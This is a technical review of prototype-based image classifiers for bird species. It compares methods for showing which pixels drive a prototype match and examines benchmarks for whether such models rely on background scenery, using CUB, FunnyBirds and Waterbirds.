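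Xu-Darme and colleagues also tested SmoothGrads, a general method for finding the pixels that affect a network's output. For each pixel, it calculates the gradient, the rate at which the similarity score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradients tend to vary erratically from one pixel to the next, so SmoothGrads adds random noise to several copies of the photo and averages their gradients.

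Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied each averaged gradient by the pixel's value. They then combined the colour channels, dropped the minus signs and blurred the result slightly. For both SmoothGrads and PRP, they kept the most important 2% of pixels.

Like PRP, SmoothGrads starts from the best cell and works back through the backbone, so it can also find evidence outside the cell's square. But a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change, while PRP divides up the score the network produced. PRP also leaves out inputs that lowered a unit's value, whereas gradients include them. The two maps may therefore differ even when neither contains a mistake.

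In one ProtoTree example, upsampling made it look as if the model was comparing tree branches, while PRP and SmoothGrads showed that it was also using the bird. Such comparisons need care because ProtoPNet's rectangle encloses the top 5% of the pixels and the other displays keep only 2%. The different thresholds alone can explain a difference in size, but not in location.

### PixPNet's narrower view

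PixPNet deals with the problem by shrinking the area of the photo that affects each cell. To choose which layer to take features from, Carmichael and colleagues cut several networks at different depths and tested them on a small subset of ImageNet, looking for a good balance between accuracy and a small area.

PixPNet replaces upsampling with an exact calculation of which pixels can affect each cell. Its heat map assigns each cell's score to every pixel in that cell's receptive field, and where fields overlap, each pixel keeps the highest score. The marked region therefore includes every pixel that could have affected the match.

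The drawback of this guarantee is a larger region. The narrowest version in the paper has an average field of 8.3% of the photo, equivalent to a square about 65 pixels wide. Such a square could contain both a bird's head and the twig behind it, and the map wouldn't show which mattered. The most accurate version, at 81.8%, has an average field of 100%, so its cells are no more local than those of an ordinary ProtoPNet.

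To compare PixPNet's maps with upsampling and PRP, Carmichael and colleagues used a test from the PRP paper. It starts with random noise and restores the photo's pixels one at a time, beginning with those that the map rates highest. A good map should bring back the original similarity score after only a few pixels. The table gives the share of pixels needed by each method on two versions of PixPNet:

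| Backbone | Average receptive field | PixPNet's map | Upsampling | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15.4% | 4.1% | 96.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNet50 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 97.8% | 100% |

Upsampling does badly with both backbones. With ResNet18, a cell depends on only about 15% of the photo on average, but the score doesn't recover until nearly all the pixels are restored. The upsampled map therefore ranks some important pixels among the lowest.

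PRP does much better than upsampling with ResNet18 but slightly worse with ResNet50. PRP also ranks last with ResNet50 on a second measure, which tracks the score throughout the test. But Gautam and colleagues found PRP better than upsampling in their version of the test, and Xu-Darme and colleagues found it better in every case they examined. PRP usually shows more accurately than upsampling which pixels produced a match, but its map is still an estimate.

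### Changing the pixels outside the rectangle

Another way to test a rectangle is to change only the part of the photo outside it. If the rectangle contained everything that affects the prototype's score, the score would stay the same. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*.

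For each CUB test photo, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw a rectangle around the top 10% of the upsampled values, instead of ProtoPNet's usual 5%. An algorithm then changes the pixels outside the rectangle in 40 small steps, choosing changes that lower the prototype's score. The benchmark reports four results:

- Location change is the share of the combined area of the old and new rectangles that they don't have in common. If an 80-pixel square moves sideways by 20 pixels, the change is 40%.
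- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's score falls. A fall from 4 to 1 is a change of 75%.
- Rank change is the number of prototypes from other species that overtake the original one.
- Accuracy change is the difference between the model's accuracy on the original photos and on the altered ones.

The original tests covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and TesNet, a ProtoPNet variant that compares vectors by projecting one onto the other instead of measuring the distance between them. All four used a ResNet34 backbone, and the scores are averages over three training runs:

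| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

In all four models, changing pixels outside the rectangle could move it and lower the score. Although the attack targeted only one prototype per photo, it lowered ProtoTree's accuracy by 12.1 points and ProtoPNet's by 8.2.

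Activation changes are hard to compare between models because each has its own formula for similarity. Suppose an attack increases the squared distance d² between a cell and a prototype from 0.02 to 0.05. ProtoPNet's score falls from 3.93 to 3.04, a drop of 23%. ProtoTree calculates similarity as e to the power of −d², so its score falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, or 3%. ProtoTree's low activation change may therefore reflect its formula more than its rectangles, especially as its accuracy fell the most.

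The activation change also depends on the type of backbone. It fell from 23.7% to 7.0% when Sacha and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a VGG16 backbone. They think the likely reason is VGG's narrower receptive field.

They also showed that changes to training can reduce the effect. They first covered random rectangles of the training photos with noise or grey. They also passed each photo through the network a second time with everything outside a prototype's active region blacked out, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. With both methods, ProtoPNet's activation change fell to 1.7% and its location change to 8.5%, with no loss of accuracy on the original photos. ProtoPool barely improved, and its location change was still 30.0%.

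These scores measure the effect an attacker can achieve, which may be larger than the effect of ordinary variation between photos. They also don't separate the bird from the background, because the area outside the rectangle can include most of the bird. A fall in the score may therefore come from altered feathers or from altered water.

### ProtoQuant and the scores in 2026

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller changes in rank and accuracy on the same benchmark. The model leaves the pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that serve as prototypes for all species. Training matches each cell to its most similar vector and moves that vector closer to the cell. A final layer then adds up the evidence for each species from each prototype's strongest match, using weights that can't be negative.

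They tested ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Tiny and with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. Transformers divide a photo into small squares and let every square exchange information with all the others. The comparison also included two other recent prototype models, ProtoViT and InfoDisent:

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
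| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.7% | 6.8% | 0.34 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 20.3% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| ProtoViT | 21.7% | 2.9% | 1.28 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.4% | 0.1% | 13.66 | 83.7% | 67.2% |

The ProtoQuant paper lists the 2023 models alongside these, but its ProtoTree row repeats ProtoPNet's figures in every column except location change, so the figures from Sacha and colleagues are preferable. The older models also had a weaker backbone, so ProtoQuant's codebook may not account for all of the improvement.

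With DeiT-Small, ProtoQuant's best score hardly changes, but the rectangle still moves by 20.3%. Janusz and colleagues attribute this movement to the inaccuracy of current methods for displaying prototypes. The small change in score doesn't mean that the prototypes are local, though, because every square in a transformer can contain information from the whole photo.

InfoDisent has the opposite problem. Its rectangle barely moves and the score of its top prototype falls only slightly, yet the model's accuracy drops by 16.5 points. A user who looked only at that rectangle could not tell that changes elsewhere in the photo had altered the answer.

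## How many prototypes really lie on the background?

A single example, such as the ProtoPNet species with five background prototypes in *Diverse by Design*, can't show how common such prototypes are. Researchers can count them using CUB's object masks, but the count depends heavily on how they draw each prototype's region. Xu-Darme and colleagues tried several methods on the same ProtoTree and found 35.4% of its prototypes on the background with upsampling, but only 0.5% with PRP.

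### Regions with almost no bird in them

For each prototype, Xu-Darme and colleagues kept the 2% of pixels that the drawing method rated highest, or about 1,004 pixels in a photo of 224 by 224. They called a region irrelevant if less than 5% of those pixels, about 50, fell on the bird. They applied this rule to the prototypes on their own training photos and to the matching regions of test photos. For ProtoTree, they included a test region only if the tree treated the prototype as present. For ProtoPNet, they used the ten regions of each photo that best matched the predicted species. The shares of irrelevant regions were:

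| Model and backbone | Regions | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Prototypes | 35.4% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| | Test regions | 51.9% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Prototypes | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| | Test regions | 8.8% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Prototypes | 15.4% | 10.0% | 11.35% |
| | Test regions | 23.3% | 16.6% | 19.9% |

For ProtoTree, 0.5% is one prototype and 35.4% is about 70. The drawing method matters much less for ProtoPNet, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped its photos to the bird. The bird then fills more of the picture, so even an inaccurate drawing is less likely to miss it. With VGG19, 10% of the prototypes still lie on the background under PRP, which would be 200 in a standard ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes.

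The 5% threshold is lenient. A region with 60 pixels on a wing and 944 on the water behind it counts as relevant. The table therefore covers only regions almost entirely outside the bird and leaves out many that are mostly outside it.

Scattered regions also satisfy the rule easily. Suppose a bird covers 10% of a photo and a drawing method picks pixels at random. About 100 of the 1,004 pixels then fall on the bird, twice as many as the rule requires. ProtoTree's upsampling marks one compact spot, which can miss the bird completely. Part of the fall from 35.4% to 0.5% may therefore come from the shape of the regions rather than from more accurate placement.

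A random baseline would show how large this effect is. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) created random maps for comparison in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, a shorter version of the same study. But they give the random results only for a different test, which measures whether the highlighted pixels affect the match.

### The deletion test

In this test, Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out the highest-rated pixels in steps of 0.1% of the photo, up to 2%. After each step they recalculated the prototype's similarity at the cell that had originally matched best. If a drawing method has found the right pixels, the similarity should fall quickly. In one example, blacking out the top 1% of pixels according to SmoothGrads left 2% of the original similarity. With PRP, blacking out 0.5% of the photo gave the same result, while blacking out the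 upsampled region had almost no effect.

They summarised each series of deletions as a score. A score of 200 means that the similarity never fell, and lower scores mean that the method found more of the pixels that mattered:

| Model and backbone | Regions | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Prototypes | 196 | 153 | 181 |
| | Test regions | 190 | 130 | 164 |
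| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Prototypes | 78 | 62 | 74 |
| | Test regions | 142 | 121 | 132 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Prototypes | 82 | 77 | 74 |
| | Test regions | 148 | 139 | 136 |

Upsampling does worst in every row. For ProtoTree, it barely beats random pixels, scoring 0.98 against their 0.99 on the shorter paper's scale, where 1 means no effect. This is strong evidence against the 35.4% figure, because the regions used to calculate it had almost no effect on the matches.

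In ProtoTree, black dots scattered at random over a photo hardly lowered the similarity, whereas the dots chosen by PRP clearly lowered it. This answers the possible objection that scattered dots might disturb a network wherever they fall, which would make any scattered map look good.

Even so, PRP found only some of the pixels that mattered. A score of 153 out of 200 means that about 77% of the similarity remained on average over the deletions. If it fell at a steady rate, about 53% was left after 2% of the pixels were deleted. For ProtoTree, Xu-Darme and colleagues had to black out around 7% of the photo before the average similarity dropped below a fifth. The relevance count excludes the pixels beyond the top 2%, which may lie on the bird or the background.

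Scores are only comparable within a row, because the two models use different similarity formulas. On its own training photo, a ProtoPNet prototype starts at the maximum similarity, which is about 9.2 in ProtoPNet's published code (where ε is 0.0001). The similarity falls to a fifth of that maximum when d² reaches about 0.19, whereas ProtoTree's does so only when d² reaches 1.61. ProtoPNet's much lower scores for prototypes therefore don't prove that PRP works better on it. The formula would also explain why ProtoPNet's test regions, which start with an imperfect match, have higher scores than its prototypes.

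### A "false sense of bias"

Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that imprecise drawings "can create a false sense of bias" by making a model appear to depend on the background when it uses the bird. For ProtoTree, their results support the narrower claim that the usual drawings greatly exaggerate how many prototypes have nothing to do with the bird. A region that includes some of the bird can still consist mostly of branches, and the model may use both.

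The phrase fits ProtoPNet with VGG19 less well. Under PRP, 10.0% of the prototypes still lie on the background, compared with 15.4% under upsampling. PRP's deletion score is only slightly better than upsampling's (77 versus 82), so the deletion test gives little reason to prefer PRP's percentage.

It is also unclear whether network design or pretraining explains why VGG19 has so many more background prototypes than ResNet50. Xu-Darme and colleagues, who do not settle the question, used a VGG19 pretrained on ImageNet and a ResNet50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photos labelled by species.

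### Much more background in the ProtoMask comparison

Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, also drew their regions with PRP, but they conclude that two models, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, "focus mostly on the background".

The paper mainly introduces a model, ProtoMask. A segmentation program, which divides pictures into objects and parts, first produces a set of masks for each photo. ProtoMask crops the photo to the box around each mask, enlarges the crop and passes it through the backbone separately, so a match can depend only on the pixels inside one crop. Meinert and colleagues tried ProtoMask with two segmentation programs, SAM2 and SLIT, and compared it with ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. All the models used a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

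The measures come from QuanProto, a software library that Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, built for testing prototype models. For each test photo, it takes the five prototypes with the highest activation and keeps the top 5% of pixels in each PRP map. Three of its measures compare this region with the bird's mask:

- Background overlap is the share of the region that lies outside the bird.
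- Object overlap is the share of the bird that the region covers.
- The inside-outside difference is the average relevance of the region's pixels on the bird minus the average for those outside it.

For example, in a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the region has about 2,509 pixels. If the bird covers 12,544 pixels, a quarter of the photo, and 1,505 of the region's pixels fall on it, background overlap is 40% and object overlap is 12%.

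Meinert and colleagues trained each model four times. They also trained the three older models on both cropped and full photos, with these average results:

| Model | Photos | Accuracy | Background overlap | Object overlap | Inside-outside difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Cropped | 68.6% | 25.8% | 10.1% | 0.03 |
| ProtoPNet | Full | 63.5% | 55.7% | 21.6% | 0.03 |
| ProtoPool | Cropped | 67.7% | 72.8% | 3.7% | −0.05 |
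| ProtoPool | Full | 67.2% | 54.6% | 21.8% | 0.01 |
| PIP-Net | Cropped | 74.4% | 62.2% | 5.0% | −0.02 |
| PIP-Net | Full | 71.8% | 77.2% | 9.9% | −0.04 |
| ProtoMask, SAM2 | Own crops | 73.0% | 29.6% | 42.6% | 0.03 |
| ProtoMask, SLIT | Own crops | 60.1% | 29.5% | 42.6% | 0.05 |

PIP-Net's background overlap varies little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. ProtoPool's varies far more, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points with cropped photos and 23.9 with full ones, so its average is a poor guide to the overlap in any one trained model.

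A model can have high background overlap without preferring the background, since the bird may occupy only a small part of the photo. Object overlap, the share of the bird that a region covers, can be compared with chance to check for this. A region made up of 5% of the photo's pixels, chosen at random, would cover about 5% of the bird. PIP-Net's object overlap on cropped photos is 5.0%, which matches chance. On full photos its regions cover 9.9% of the bird, about twice the chance level, even though their background overlap is higher than on cropped photos. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool reach about four times the chance level on full photos. In all three full-photo cases, the regions contain more background than bird but cover more of the bird than chance would.

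The inside-outside differences are all close to zero, so an average pixel in the region has about the same relevance on either side of the bird's edge. Meinert and colleagues suggest that this could happen if prototypes follow the bird's outline. The measure itself may also contribute, because QuanProto removes the lower 95% of pixels before it calculates the averages, and Schlinge and colleagues note that the remaining values are probably fairly uniform. The averages also ignore how many pixels lie on each side. A region with 2,000 pixels on grass and 500 on feathers would score zero if all of them had equal relevance. The small negative values for PIP-Net are therefore weak evidence that it focuses on the background.

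### Why the two studies differ

The results seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. If every region of a model has 10% of its pixels on the bird and 90% on water, none is irrelevant by the rule in the Xu-Darme study, but the model's background overlap is 90%.

Schlinge and colleagues found signs that such mixtures are common. They pruned a ProtoPNet using the method Chen and colleagues had proposed for removing background prototypes. This removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes but barely reduced the background overlap. They infer that the prototypes are complex mixtures that can't easily be sorted into bird prototypes and background prototypes.

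The studies also share only one combination of model, backbone design and photos, ProtoPNet with ResNet50 on cropped photos. Under PRP, Xu-Darme and colleagues found 8.0% of its test regions almost entirely outside the bird, and Meinert and colleagues found an average background overlap of 25.8%. These figures measure different things, so both can be true. The more worrying figures are for PIP-Net and ProtoPool, which Xu-Darme and colleagues didn't test, and the most reassuring are for ProtoTree, which is missing from the ProtoMask comparison.

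Xu-Darme and colleagues suggested measuring ProtoPool in future work, because its score subtracts the average similarity in a photo, which should discourage background prototypes. But in the ProtoMask results, ProtoPool has nearly the same background overlap as ProtoPNet on full photos and far more on cropped ones.

Xu-Darme and colleagues counted every prototype once on its own training photo, whereas QuanProto takes the five most active prototypes in each test photo. A few common prototypes can therefore dominate QuanProto's averages. If a PIP-Net has 1,000 prototypes and five of them respond to sky, leaves or grass, those five are only 0.5% of the total but could be among the most active five in most photos. A highly active prototype in PIP-Net can also have no influence on the prediction, because a prototype for sky, for example, can have a weight of zero for every species. On full photos,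 only 575 of the 2,048 prototypes had a nonzero weight in the final layer.

Full photos contain more background than cropped ones, and using them raised the background overlap of ProtoPNet by about 30 points and of PIP-Net by 15. Cropping can't explain ProtoTree's good result, because Xu-Darme and colleagues trained it on full photos. If anything, cropping should have made the ProtoMask comparison look better.

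A ResNet50 pretrained to distinguish species on iNaturalist may respond more to plumage than one pretrained on ImageNet's mixture of objects and animals. This would fit both studies, but neither changed only the pretraining. Better features don't guarantee better prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a ProtoPNet with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a very large photo collection. The ProtoPNet reached about 88% accuracy on CUB, but in the two photos they show, its strongest matches were mostly outside the bird. They drew these matches as heat maps of the similarity scores, so the pictures have the usual weakness of upsampling.

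**Training quality.** Meinert and colleagues used one training routine for all the models and expected it to lower their performance. Their ProtoPNet scored 68.6% on cropped photos, compared with 83.1% for the ProtoTree in the Xu-Darme study. They also gave PIP-Net a feature map of 7 by 7 cells instead of the original 28 by 28, so each cell covers 16 times as much of the photo and is more likely to include both bird and background. The high overlap may therefore apply less to a PIP-Net trained as originally intended.

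Schlinge and colleagues tested how stable the PRP drawings are by adding faint noise to the photo outside the box around each region. In PIP-Net, the prototype's similarity changed by only 0.03%, but the location change was 43.5%. The boxes for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool moved by similar amounts. A single PRP drawing can therefore show a match in quite the wrong place, although random errors should partly cancel out in an average over thousands of photos.

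The same noise changed ProtoPool's similarity by 44%, so pixels outside the box strongly affect its matches. Background overlap calculated from inside the box therefore describes only part of the evidence ProtoPool uses, much as the top 2% of pixels did for ProtoTree.

### Comprehensiveness and foreground purity

Later papers have introduced other ways to compare prototypes with the objects in a photo. The comprehensiveness score from Zhu and colleagues measures how well all the prototypes of a species together cover the bird. For each prototype of the correct species, they rescale the similarity map so that its values run from 0 to 1 and keep the area above a chosen threshold. They then merge these areas and compare the result with the bird's mask:

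comprehensiveness = area shared by the merged regions and the bird / area covered by either of them

The comprehensiveness score is meant to complement the distinctiveness score, which is high when the prototypes of a species match different places. Five prototypes that match five different bits of sky would score very high on distinctiveness but zero on comprehensiveness.

A single background prototype is much harder to detect. Suppose a bird covers 100 cells and four prototypes together cover 80 of them, giving a score of 80%. If a fifth prototype adds ten cells of sky, the score drops only to 80/110, or about 73%, although one prototype in five is entirely on the background. If the fifth prototype instead covers only cells that the other four already cover, the score stays at 80%.

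A low score is also ambiguous. Three prototypes that all match the same 15 cells on the bird's head would score only 15% without touching the background. Zhu and colleagues found that ProtoPNet had very low comprehensiveness and attributed this to its failure to cover several parts of the bird, but matches on the background would also lower the score. Rescaling also gives every map a maximum of 1, so even a prototype that matches nothing well gets a region.

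*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) measures foreground purity, which excludes the background entirely. Its model, also called DisParQ, learns 1,024 visual concepts without class labels, using features from an unchanged DINOv2 backbone. It describes each picture with at most 16 concepts and assigns each location to exactly one of them. A concept plays much the same role as a prototype shared by all classes.

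To calculate foreground purity, Pardyl and colleagues find the object part that each concept covers most often. They add up the cells where concept and part agree in this way, then divide by the number of annotated object cells:

foreground purity = sum over concepts of the cells on each concept's most common part / all annotated object cells

Suppose a concept covers 30 wing cells, 10 tail cells and 500 sky cells. It adds 30 to the numerator and 40 to the denominator. The sky cells aren't counted in either, so a concept that covers the wing and the sky in every image could have perfect purity. On CUB, the measure uses only cells that contain one of the 15 annotated body points, so it also ignores most of the bird.

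On PartImageNet, a set of photos with masks for 40 kinds of object part, DisParQ had a foreground purity of 81.5%. ProtoQuant scored 82.1% after the first stage of training, which uses no class labels, and 71.7% after the second, which uses them. PIP-Net fell from 68.5% to 59.3% between the same two stages. These drops mean that the concepts mixed different parts or left more of the object unassigned. Foreground purity doesn't measure whether the concepts also spread into the background.

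Pardyl and colleagues also report impurity, which is the entropy of a concept's activation over the different parts, with the background counted as one more category. A concept split equally between wing and sky has an impurity of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A concept that stays on wings has an impurity of 0, the best possible score, but so does a concept that marks only sky, because all of its activation falls in the background category.

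## Does a prototype on the background show that the classifier relies on it?

Researchers often infer from the location of prototypes that a classifier uses the background to identify birds, although counting background prototypes shows only where they lie. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues note that some of KMEx's patch prototypes capture background regions and take this as a sign that the model "has learned to exploit background cues". Meinert and colleagues likewise infer from background overlap that PIP-Net and ProtoPool use a lot of background information to classify birds.

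The conclusion may be true, but it depends on a chain of separate claims:

1. The region displayed for the prototype lies on the background.
2. The prototype's vector encodes background pixels rather than part of a nearby bird.
3. The prototype matches photos of some species better than others, so it can help to tell them apart.
4. Matches with the prototype change the classifier's answers.
5. The answers become wrong when the background changes.

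A classifier relies on the background if the background affects its answers. That reliance is a shortcut only if the classifier also misidentifies birds when they appear against backgrounds unusual for their species.

The KMEx paper's evidence is a figure of patch prototypes for ten of the 200 species. Some of the regions lie on the background, but Gautam and colleagues don't count them. The figure only indirectly supports the claim that the vectors encode background pixels. A cell over open water probably does encode water, but a ResNet34 cell can also carry information from elsewhere in the photo. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that most of the apparent background prototypes in ProtoTree no longer appeared to be on the background once PRP traced the matches back to their pixels.

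The figure can't support the other three claims. Gautam and colleagues did not compare the prototypes' matches across species, and they did not alter any backgrounds. Background cells do count in the patch vote, but their votes may be split among many species or go to the species that would have won without them.

It is also unclear which model is supposed to have learned this. KMEx finds its patch prototypes after the ResNet34 is trained, so they summarise the information in the backbone's cells. They don't show which of that information the original ResNet34 used to classify photos.

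### Why k-means puts prototypes on the background anyway

K-means places its centres to minimise the sum of squared distances between each cell and its nearest centre. KMEx runs k-means on one species at a time, without information about which cells distinguish that species from others. If much of each photo is background, some centres will almost inevitably fall on it.

Suppose a species has 1,470 training cells, of which 980 show background and 490 show the bird, and nine of its ten k-means centres are already on the bird. The background cells have an average squared distance of 4 from the nearest centre. Placing the last centre among them would lower that average to 1 and reduce the total squared distance by 980 × 3 = 2,940. Placing it on the bird might lower the average for the bird cells from 1 to 0.9, which would reduce the total by only 490 × 0.1 = 49. K-means therefore places the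 last centre on the background, regardless of whether the same scenery also appears behind other species.

The same would happen even if the backbone had learned to discard scenery completely. If it gave every background cell in every photo the same vector, k-means would still put a centre at that vector for each species, producing 200 identical prototypes. Their rectangles would land on water, branches and sky, although the vectors would contain no information about them. Background prototypes are therefore expected in KMEx whether or not the model uses background cues, so finding some is very weak evidence that it does.

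The inference is somewhat stronger for ProtoPNet, whose prototypes develop while the network learns to tell species apart. The separation cost also discourages prototypes that match other species' photos. But a prototype can still be useless. A sky prototype that scores about 3 on almost every photo raises its species' score by about the same amount each time, which doesn't help identify the bird.

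Even a match that raises a species' score may not change the classifier's answer. In the woodpecker example from Chen and colleagues, the correct species led its rival by 15.85 points, and the correct species' second-best match contributed 4.95 points. If that match had been on bark instead of the wing, removing it would still have left a lead of 10.9 points.

### When a wing prototype depends on the water

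A classifier with no background prototypes may still rely on the background. If nearly all the training photos of a gull show a white wing against blue water, a prototype copied from one of these wings may encode the contrast between white and blue as well as the feathers. It might then match poorly on a photo of the gull against pale sand, even though its rectangle had always been on the bird.

Janusz and colleagues use PIP-Net to illustrate a related problem, in which changing an irrelevant part of a photo can change which prototypes are most active. They suggest that ProtoQuant's results on the spatial misalignment benchmark are stable because its backbone can filter out background noise. However, that benchmark makes only small changes to both bird and background and never replaces a sea with a forest, so a model could do well on it and still depend on habitat.

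To find out whether a classifier relies on the background, researchers have to change the background while leaving the bird alone.

### Removing background objects in FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, made this possible by generating the pictures themselves. Their 50 artificial species each have a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, attached to the same neutral body. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A program adds random objects to the background, so the background contains no information about the species. Hesse and colleagues confirmed that images with all the bird parts removed could be classified no better than by guessing.

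Background independence was measured by removing the background objects one at a time. An object counts as unimportant if removing it lowers the target class's score by less than 5%. For example, a fall from 20 to 19.2 (4%) is within the limit, but a fall from 20 to 18 (10%) is not. Background independence is the share of objects that are unimportant, so the best possible result is 1.00.

ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 1.00. Opłatek and colleagues trained their own versions, which scored 1.00 with ResNet-50, 0.99 with VGG19 and 0.98 with DenseNet169. The lowest score among the models that Hesse and colleagues tested was 0.87, for a B-cos network, a type designed to make its calculations easier to explain.

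Yet many of the regions ProtoPNet displayed were not on the parts that distinguish the species. Of 1,000 regions that Hesse and colleagues examined in test images, 26.3% touched none of the five parts. Some of these may have been on the neutral body, which doesn't count as a part, but the paper's examples include regions that show only background. In a separate test, removing some objects and bird parts made little difference, but the bounding boxes still marked 42% of them as important. Similarity maps marked 39%, according to the corrected results from Opłatek and colleagues.

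In FunnyBirds, ProtoPNet displayed background regions, but removing background objects hardly affected its score for the target class. This is a counterexample to the KMEx paper's inference that a classifier relies on the background if its prototypes show it.

ProtoPNet may still use the background in CUB, where the scenery helps to identify the species. The FunnyBirds backgrounds are random, so they don't help a network to identify the class. Hesse and colleagues also tried real photos as backgrounds and found that networks learned to ignore those too.

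The test may also miss some reliance because it removes only one object at a time. If two similar objects both match a prototype, removing one leaves the other, and the score hardly changes. Several objects could each lower the score by 4% without any of them counting as important.

### Shuffling the backgrounds in CUB

In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) trained some ProtoPNet networks on whole CUB photos and others on photos with the background removed. They then tested both on CUB photos in which they had shuffled the backgrounds among the species.

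For each species, they compared the two networks' F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of photos labelled as a species that really show it) with recall (the share of that species' photos that the network finds). If the network trained on whole photos scores lower, it has learned something from the scenery that stops working when the scenery changes. The comparison may understate the problem, because the networks trained on birds alone were tested on real backgrounds without having been trained on any.

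Bontempelli and colleagues used this comparison to choose the 20 species with the largest differences, then focused on the five most affected. With two prototypes per species, ProtoPNet had learned prototypes of branches for two of the five and of sky for a third. Background prototypes and a harmful reliance on the background therefore occur together in some species. But because the researchers selected species for this reliance, the result doesn't show how common the problem is across all 200.

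Within this small group, the location of a prototype was a poor guide to performance. The table gives ProtoPNet's results on the test photos. Activation precision measures how much of a prototype's activation falls on the bird:

| Species | F1 score | Precision, prototype 1 | Precision, prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
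| D | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| E | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Species C has the prototype with by far the most activation on the background, but it also has the second-highest F1 score. Its other prototype, which is almost entirely on the bird, may compensate for the one on the background. Some species are also easier to recognise than others, so five species are too few to establish a general rule.

Bontempelli and colleagues also planted an artificial shortcut. Using five species, they added a coloured square to the training photos of three, with a different colour for each species and a random position in each photo. The test photos had no squares. ProtoPNet learned the squares as prototypes and did much worse on the test photos than a ProtoPNet trained without them. Because the experimenters controlled the cue and then removed it, this result shows that the classifier relied on the squares.

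### Waterbirds

The best-known test of this kind for ordinary classifiers is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. They cut birds out of CUB photos and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photos of environments. The classifier only has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds and waterfowl such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

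In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the numbers:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half of the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water. A classifier that used only the background would be right for 95% of the training photos but only 50% of the test photos, because it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

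Average accuracy can hide such failures, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. For the background-only classifier, it would be 0%.

Roder and Schweighofer tested an ordinary ResNet50 with and without the 240 training photos that break the pattern. They also tested AutoBackSwap, their own method, which cuts out the birds during training and pastes them onto backgrounds from other photos. The last three models in the table are general-purpose ones that had no training on Waterbirds:

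| Model | Training photos that break the pattern | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 240 | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet50 | None | 68.4% | 33.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | None | 95.1% | 92.2% |
| CLIP | – | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3 | – | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | – | 86.5% | 70.6% |

The 240 exceptions are only 5% of the training photos, but without them the ResNet50's worst-group accuracy falls by more than 40 points. Its average accuracy without them is 68.4%, well above 50%, so it still uses some information about the birds.

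Qwen3-VL's worst-group accuracy was 70.6% even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. The background may not be the only reason for the general-purpose models' low scores, since a model can also lack a reliable way to determine which species count as waterbirds.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, likewise report a worst-group accuracy above 90% when the training data contains no exceptions. Before training on Waterbirds, they paste each cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds and train the network to give all pictures of the same bird nearly the same vector. CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that match images with text, had worst-group accuracies of about 51% without this step or any training on Waterbirds.

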